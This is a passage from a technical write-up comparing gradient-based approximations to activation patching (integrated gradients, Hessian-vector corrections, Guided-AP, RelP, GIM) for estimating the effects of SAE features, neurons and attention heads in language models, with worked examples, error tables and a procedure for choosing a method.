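Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the clean value with an average of slopes along the path to the patch value:

estimate = (f_patch − f_clean) × (1/N) Σ_k m′(f_k)

Here f_1 to f_N are points between the two values, and m′(f_k) is the slope of the metric at each point. If only this feature changes, the estimate approaches the true effect as N grows, because the total change in a function is the integral of its slope.

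Marks and colleagues use 10 evenly spaced points. These start at the patch value and stop one step short of the clean value. (Their printed formula adds up the slopes without dividing by 10, but the estimate needs the average.)

The choice of points matters. For the saturating response from earlier, m(f) = 3f/(1 + f), changing f from 4 to 0 has a true effect of −2.4, but the gradient estimate is −0.48.

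- With points at 0, 0.4 and so on up to 3.6, the average slope is 0.763 and the estimate is −3.05. This is 27% too large, because the average includes the steepest slope, at f = 0, but not the flattest one, at f = 4.
- Arora and colleagues write the same method with points that include the clean value and leave out the patch value. That gives −1.90.
- Ten midpoints, at 0.2, 0.6 and so on up to 3.8, give −2.36.

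Midpoints take no extra compute. Four of them give −2.21, which is closer to the true value than the estimate from ten points that include only one endpoint.

### Second-order corrections

Integrated gradients samples the path, while a second-order correction stays at the clean value and uses the curvature there. Zhang and Wang compute the leading term of the error and add it to the estimate:

corrected estimate = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

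The Hessian H with respect to a 768-dimensional activation has about 590,000 entries, but the formula uses only the vector Hδ. A Hessian-vector product (HVP) gives this vector without building H. The code computes the gradient g, takes the dot product g · δ, and differentiates the result with respect to the activation. This takes one forward and two backward passes.

This is the only correction with published error figures for SAE features' effects on the output. In GPT-2 Small, it cut the mean absolute error by 81.5% at layer 5, to 0.000009, and by 85.5% at layer 9, to 0.000097. By the earlier calculation, the maximum number of features with a true effect above the 0.1 cutoff but an estimate of zero falls from one to none at layer 5 and from 16 to two at layer 9.

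However, the uncorrected estimates in that test already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects. It is unknown how well the correction works for features where it is most needed, such as in early layers or when zeroing features in the Gemma models.

A single correction can also fail badly when the edit is large. On the saturating curve, it changed an estimate of +12 to −36. To address this, Zhang and Wang divide the edit into K equal steps and compute a new gradient and HVP at the start of each. The bound on the remaining error then falls as 1/K².

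| Method | Backward passes | f from 4 to 0 | f from 0 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True effect (one exact patch) | 0 | −2.40 | +2.40 |
| Attribution patching | 1 | −0.48 | +12.00 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points starting at the patch value | 10 | −3.05 | +1.90 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 midpoints | 10 | −2.36 | +2.36 |
| HVP correction, one step | 2 | −0.86 | −36.00 |
| HVP correction, five steps | 10 | −2.06 | +1.41 |

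Zhang and Wang saw a similar overshoot for attention heads in Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task. These are their errors for the five heads with the largest effects, relative to the range of the true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
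| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |

In the Gemma-2-2B row, the last two methods agree with each other almost perfectly but leave an error of about 40%, even though both should approach the true effect. For Pythia-410M, the error goes from 17.3% to 18.5% when integrated gradients uses 35 points instead of 10. Most of the remaining error therefore probably comes from something other than curvature, possibly a slight difference between the intervention being estimated and the one performed in the activation patching runs.

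To save compute, Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components with a high reliability score. On GPT-2, they report 97% of the benefit for 28% of the compute. But the score is calculated from the correction, so anyone who has a component's score already has its correction. The score is more useful for deciding which components to patch exactly. For the head L4H11, one exact patch gives the true effect, while the HVP correction raises the estimate to 0.404, only about half of the true effect, and the rank to 12th.

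### Correcting one feature at a time, or all at once

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* shows in a timing test how slow it is to correct components one at a time. The test used factual statements and the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 in each layer. The HVP and integrated gradients methods corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

| Method | Neurons corrected or patched | Relative error (sum over sum) | Seconds per layer |
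| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| HVP, one step | 256 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Integrated gradients, 4 points | 256 | 1.76% | 73.3 |
| HVP, five steps | 256 | 1.76% | 169.2 |
| Activation patching | 14,336 | 0% | 53.4 |

Correcting 256 neurons with integrated gradients took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. Even the one-step HVP took about 19 times as long per neuron as an exact patch. In the same paper's separate measurement on Qwen3-8B, one HVP took about as long as 15 exact patches. Exact patches need no backward pass, and a GPU can run many of them in one batch.

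Marks and colleagues avoid this problem by moving all of a dictionary's features along their paths together, so each pass gives slopes for all of them. Features that affect one another can't share a pass, so the number of passes depends on how many dictionaries lie one after another. Pythia-70M has 19 dictionaries, but attention and the MLP run in parallel in each block, which leaves 13 stages. With ten points per stage, the method needs 130 forward-backward passes, which take about as much compute as 390 forward passes. Measuring the exact effect of zeroing each active feature in a ten-token sentence would take more than 18,000 forward passes.

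Moving features together, however, includes their interactions in each feature's estimate. In the earlier example, where the metric is s + 0.2s² and each of 20 features adds 0.1 to s, one feature has a true effect of 0.102. If all 20 move together, the average slope is 1.4, so integrated gradients gives each feature 0.14. Adding integration points doesn't bring this closer to 0.102, because 0.14 is the feature's exact share of the joint effect. The example is unfavorable to integrated gradients, since attribution patching was already accurate to 2%. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, where the gradient estimates were much worse, Marks and colleagues still improved them by moving features together.

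A Hessian-vector product (HVP) for the whole edit δ has the same weakness. Multiplying each feature's own edit by its part of Hδ adds that feature's interactions with all the others, and again gives 0.14. Zhang and Wang give two figures for the compute their correction needs. When they compare methods, they give two backward passes per head, but when they explain how the method scales, they give two per prompt for all heads together. Only the per-head computation gives the isolated correction in their formula.

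*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* tests a correction that flips the direction of each component's edit at random, computes a Hessian-vector product (HVP), and averages over many repetitions. This removes the interactions between components on average, but they still add noise. For the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B on the indirect-object task, the noise from one repetition was a median of 77 times the curvature being measured. Noise falls with the square root of the number of repetitions, so reducing it to the size of the curvature would take about 77², or 6,000, HVPs, while patching every head exactly takes 1,152 forward passes.

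*Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced a form of integrated gradients for edges that takes even less compute. It blends the clean and contrasting inputs and computes all later activations from the blend, so N passes cover the whole model. Its flaw, as Arora and colleagues point out, is that it multiplies a component's average gradient by its total change, even if most of that change happens in one part of the path. This could matter a lot for sparse features, which may stay at zero for most of the path and then switch on. Conductance, an older method, fixes this by multiplying the gradient at each step by the component's change during that step.

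### Guided-AP

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* proposes a method called Guided-AP, which learns a correction from exact patches. It relies on the finding that many components on one prompt have errors of the same sign. With a budget of 256 exact patches per layer, it works like this:

1. Compute gradient estimates for all components and sort them by size.
2. Divide the sorted list into eight equal groups and patch eight randomly chosen components from each group, 64 in total.
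3. Take the median error of those 64 and add it to every estimate that remains unmeasured.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the largest estimates.

Guided-AP had a lower mean absolute error than patching only the largest estimates for the same amount of time. On Gemma-2-9B neurons, the error was lower by 17% for indirect objects, 26% for factual statements and 20% for verb agreement. The reductions were 11 to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% on Qwen3-32B. Guided-AP took 1.3 to 2.1 seconds per layer on Gemma-2-9B.

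The sample has to cover the whole range of estimates. When the researchers computed the median error only from the components with the largest estimates, the shift increased the average error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on two of the three Gemma tasks.

A lower average error doesn't necessarily mean fewer false negatives. Both Guided-AP and the simpler strategy recovered nearly all of the ten largest effects on each prompt, so there was little room for improvement. The shift also does little to correct a badly underestimated component. If a feature has a true effect of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.02, and the median error is 0.001, its estimate becomes 0.021. Guided-AP finds such a feature only if the sample includes it.

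The paper tests only neurons and attention heads. Applying Guided-AP to SAE features would first require removing every feature whose coefficient doesn't change, because otherwise most of the sampled errors, and therefore their median, would be exactly zero. It is also unknown whether feature errors on the same prompt tend to share a sign.

A second version of Guided-AP learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts and adds it to the component's average estimate. On factual statements, 1,600 exact patches spread over 50 prompts cut the error in the average effects of attention heads by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B. But on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%, probably because it measured only the heads with large estimates on each prompt, and their errors on those prompts weren't typical. Where the correction helped, the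 researchers calculated that it would take roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to offset the initial compute. They found no clear gain in recall of the ten largest average effects.

A researcher can also use these errors to choose which components to patch, but that didn't reliably improve recall either. With 16 exact patches per prompt, recall of the ten largest effects fell by 3 to 7 percentage points in some indirect-object settings.

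### Changing the backward pass

RelP, from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, takes only one backward pass because it changes how the gradient flows through the model. The forward pass stays the same. In the backward pass, RelP does the following:

- It freezes attention weights and normalization, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their replacement model.
- It treats an activation function as its input times a constant. For GELU, which multiplies an input z by a factor Φ(z), it keeps Φ(z) fixed.
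- It halves the gradient where a gated MLP multiplies two functions of its input.

These rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the output. Its goal differs from predicting the effect of changing one feature. For example, if the activation function is 3f/(1 + f), RelP writes it as f times 3/(1 + f) and holds the second factor at its clean value.

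| Edit | True effect | Gradient estimate | RelP estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to 0 | −2.40 | −0.48 | −2.40 |
| 4 to 3 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.60 |
| 0 to 4 | +2.40 | +12.00 | +12.00 |

RelP is exact when the edit sets the function's whole input to zero, but its estimate is four times too large for the smaller edit. Similarly, the halving rule corrects the double counting described earlier when an edit sets a gated MLP's whole input to zero, but it can be wrong for single features. A single feature usually supplies only a small share of both factors, so the ordinary gradient is already nearly right, and halving it may make the feature's effect through the MLP look about half as large as it is.

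Like the frozen replacement model, RelP freezes attention weights, so it misses any feature that acts only by changing where the model attends.

RelP nevertheless agrees with activation patching much better than standard attribution patching does for large components. On 100 indirect-object prompts, it raised the Pearson correlation for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large from 0.006 to 0.956. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found higher correlations across eight models, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Halving every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged, so these results don't show whether the estimated effects are the right size.

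For SAE features, the published tests of RelP measure the faithfulness of the circuits it finds, not the accuracy of each estimate. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues compared the two methods on verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, where integrated gradients used 10 backward passes and RelP used one. RelP gave slightly better circuits for SAEs on MLP outputs but no improvement for SAEs on the residual stream.

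The largest gain was for neurons. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfectly faithful and complete, which made them as sparse as SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues also used the activations inside the MLP as neurons instead of the coordinates of its output, which earlier comparisons had used. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Some of the apparent advantage of SAE features therefore came from the choice of neurons and attribution method.

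RelP's advantage is smaller on a benchmark for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs. Arora and colleagues report how far faithfulness is from its ideal value of 1, averaged over circuit sizes, for five tasks in Llama-3.1. The average distance across tasks is 0.08 for both RelP and ordinary attribution patching, and 0.10 for integrated gradients over blended inputs.

RelP studies can also use different linearization points. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* patches clean values into the corrupted run, so it takes the RelP gradient there. This is like moving from the first row to the third in the table above.

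GIM, from Edin and colleagues, changes the backward pass through attention in another way. When one position loses attention weight, others gain it, which can hide the first position's contribution. GIM removes the part of the gradient that represents this compensation. In the earlier example of two positions with identical values, GIM can credit both, even though changing either score alone has no effect.

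This may help find redundant parts of a circuit, but it moves the estimates away from what activation patching measures. Zhang and Wang found that GIM had a higher error than attribution patching for the five most important attention heads in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, the error was 18% with attribution patching and 55% with GIM. In a test on Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, so it may improve the estimates for typical heads while worsening those for the most important ones. None of these tests included SAE or transcoder features.

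For circuits made of edges between heads and MLPs, Zhang and Wang's five-step HVP correction was more faithful than attribution patching and integrated gradients over blended inputs in five of six settings. The gain came from exact corrections for isolated edges rather than from a shared pass, which would take less compute.

### Choosing a method

The following procedure is for effects on the model's output. (For effects on a later TopK feature, a better gradient helps little unless the researcher also recomputes the selection.)

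**1. Exact patching may be fast enough to make corrections unnecessary.** Only features whose coefficients change need patching. By the count in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, that is at most 31,100 per example in Gemma-2-2B. Exact patches of neurons in the larger Gemma-2-9B took about 0.004 to 0.009 seconds each on one graphics processor. At that speed, 31,100 patches would take two to five minutes per prompt, which is slow for thousands of prompts but reasonable for a few dozen.

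**2. Otherwise, the next step is to test the gradient estimates in each layer.** This means sorting the features that change by the size of their estimates, dividing them into eight equal groups, and patching eight features from each group, which takes 64 forward passes per layer. It is also worth patching the features whose coefficients change most, since the error grows with the square of the change.

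**3. Choose a correction for each layer based on the errors.**

| Situation | Method | Extra compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small errors, as in the tested middle layers with contrasting values | Keep the gradient estimates | None |
| Many estimates too small, as in the first layers of Pythia-70M | Integrated gradients at midpoints, with all features in a dictionary moving together | About 10 forward and backward passes per dictionary |
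| Large errors mainly for large edits, as may happen when zeroing features | Patch the features with large edits exactly | One forward pass per feature |
| Most errors similar in size and sign | Add the median error, as in Guided-AP | None beyond the sample |
| A metric with zero gradient on the clean run, such as KL divergence from that run | Integrated gradients at midpoints | About 10 forward and backward passes per dictionary |

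Comparing the integrated-gradients estimates with the exact effects from step 2 shows whether the switch helped. If the new estimates are no closer than the old ones, interactions between features may be the reason, and the remaining compute is better used for exact patches.

**4. Patching the best candidates from more than one list.** Running RelP as well adds only one backward pass, and it fails in different cases from attribution patching. Features that rank high on either method's list are worth patching exactly, as are those just below the cutoff. It is unknown how many false negatives this would recover for SAE features.

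**5. Estimate recall by sampling every range of estimates.** The 64 patches in step 2 are enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. Suppose 20,000 features change, and the researcher divides them into three ranges:

| Range of estimates | Features | Patched exactly | Important features found | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 500 | 500 | 90 | 90 |
| Medium | 2,500 | 250 | 2 | 20 |
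| Small | 17,000 | 340 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to about 150 |

The researcher patched a tenth of the medium range, so each important feature found there counts as ten. If the circuit includes only the 90 important features from the top range, its estimated recall is 90/110, or 82%. None of the 340 patched features with small estimates were important, but about 0.9% of that range still could be, so recall could be as low as 90/260, or 35%, even if the medium estimate is exact. Extra patches in the small range would reduce this uncertainty most. Patching random subsets of features together, as Kramár and colleagues do, can test that range with fewer passes when there are many prompts.
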